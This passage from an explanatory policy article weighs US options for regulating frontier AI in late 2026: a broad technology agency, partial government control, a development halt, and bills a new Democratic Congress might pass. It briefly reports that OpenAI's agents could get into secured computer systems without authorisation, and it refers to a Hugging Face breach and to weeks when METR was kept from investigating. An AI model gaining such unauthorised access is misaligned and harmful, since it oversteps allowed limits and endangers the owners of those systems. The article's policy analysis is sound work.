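Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new agency to regulate the wider technology industry. AI developers train models on data from websites and data brokers, rent computers from cloud companies, and reach customers through browsers and app stores. A law for a few frontier developers would not address the problems in those markets. Congress has made this mistake before by passing narrow privacy laws in response to individual scandals. In 1988, for example, it passed a law on video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

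In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) also start with the power of the largest technology companies. They would make data centre developers pay for the burdens they put on local communities, and they want AI to be available to everyone on fair terms. Neither proposal would follow from the goal of preventing catastrophes.

Their diagnosis is convincing, but a broad law would take longer to pass. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft law on AI in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they divided it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. A law that also covered privacy, app stores and cloud computing would be even harder to pass. Congress could instead start with a small office for frontier AI, give it the power to hire and investigate,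 and move it into a larger agency later. The risk is that Congress would then feel it had done enough.

### Should the government take partial control?

Soft nationalisation is a gradual form of state control. Private shareholders stay, but the government gains influence through contracts, seats on the board, approval of senior managers, or limits on who may buy the product. The US government went further in 2008, when it took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives but left their shares in private hands.

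Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, gradually absorb other frontier projects, and train models in a few heavily protected facilities. Access to scarce chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. He argues that the partnership would be more legitimate and secure than a project run by large technology companies or one country.

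This plan has an advantage over ordinary regulation because officials would control the stage at which the danger begins. It would also end the race among the companies that joined. But the government would be judging its own work, a conflict similar to the one Congress created the NRC to end in nuclear power.

Officials may also use influence over a company for purposes other than safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 during a national security scandal, and Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it. Rival countries might see the partnership as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, though Belfield hopes for eventual agreements with them. A partnership would still need an independent regulator, as the Tennessee Valley Authority needs the NRC.

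### Should development stop first?

A new regulator would need years to hire staff and write rules, while the leading model changes every few weeks. Halting AI development would stop the regulator from falling further behind. Wiblin wants at least a slowdown while models are close to human ability, so that developers have time to study their models' behavior and check the models' work. He cites growing evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares continuing development to playing Russian roulette.

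In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons, to halt all frontier AI development. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

A halt would still require a regulator to define the banned work, find large training runs and inspect the companies. If only the United States stopped, foreign developers could continue. A halt also needs a rule for ending it. The Sanders and Casar bill includes such a rule for its pause on training but would ban superintelligence permanently.

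Its definition may also be too broad. Crowell & Moring's summary lists several criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to get into secured computer systems without authorisation. If that criterion were enough, OpenAI's agents would have qualified in July. Supporters could reasonably reply that this shows how late it already is. The argument for a halt is strongest if the danger is both close and global, but a global halt would require other governments' agreement and a way to check their compliance.

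### What Congress could pass

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026 and take control of both in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many new laws on AI systems and data centres. The Associated Press reports that there is no consensus yet on which ideas to include.

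If every Democrat votes for a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. President Trump could then veto it. Overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump has dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

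Republican voters are less opposed to stricter AI regulation than their president. In an October survey that Schneier and Sanders cite, 61% of them wanted it, compared with 80% of Democrats. Wiblin still thinks that overriding a veto of a strong bill would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach.

Congress can avoid confronting the president directly by attaching AI rules to bills he can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Limits on chip exports are the most likely example, since Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have supported adding them. Wiblin would use the same method to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also sees signs of enough support in both parties for protecting whistleblowers, making incident reports compulsory and requiring developers to keep a way to shut down their models.

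Of the bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the regulated-firm model. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published changes that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast reports that the changes would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. This would fill one of the gaps in the original bill.

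Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and the bill may need his party's votes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow several different sets of rules. But Democrats have little reason to give up working state laws for a weaker federal one, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 whatever Congress does.

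National Law Review expects oversight to come before legislation. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, those leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, which the president cannot veto. They could use subpoenas to get a full account of the two months before the attack on Hugging Face, including the weeks that OpenAI did not let METR investigate.
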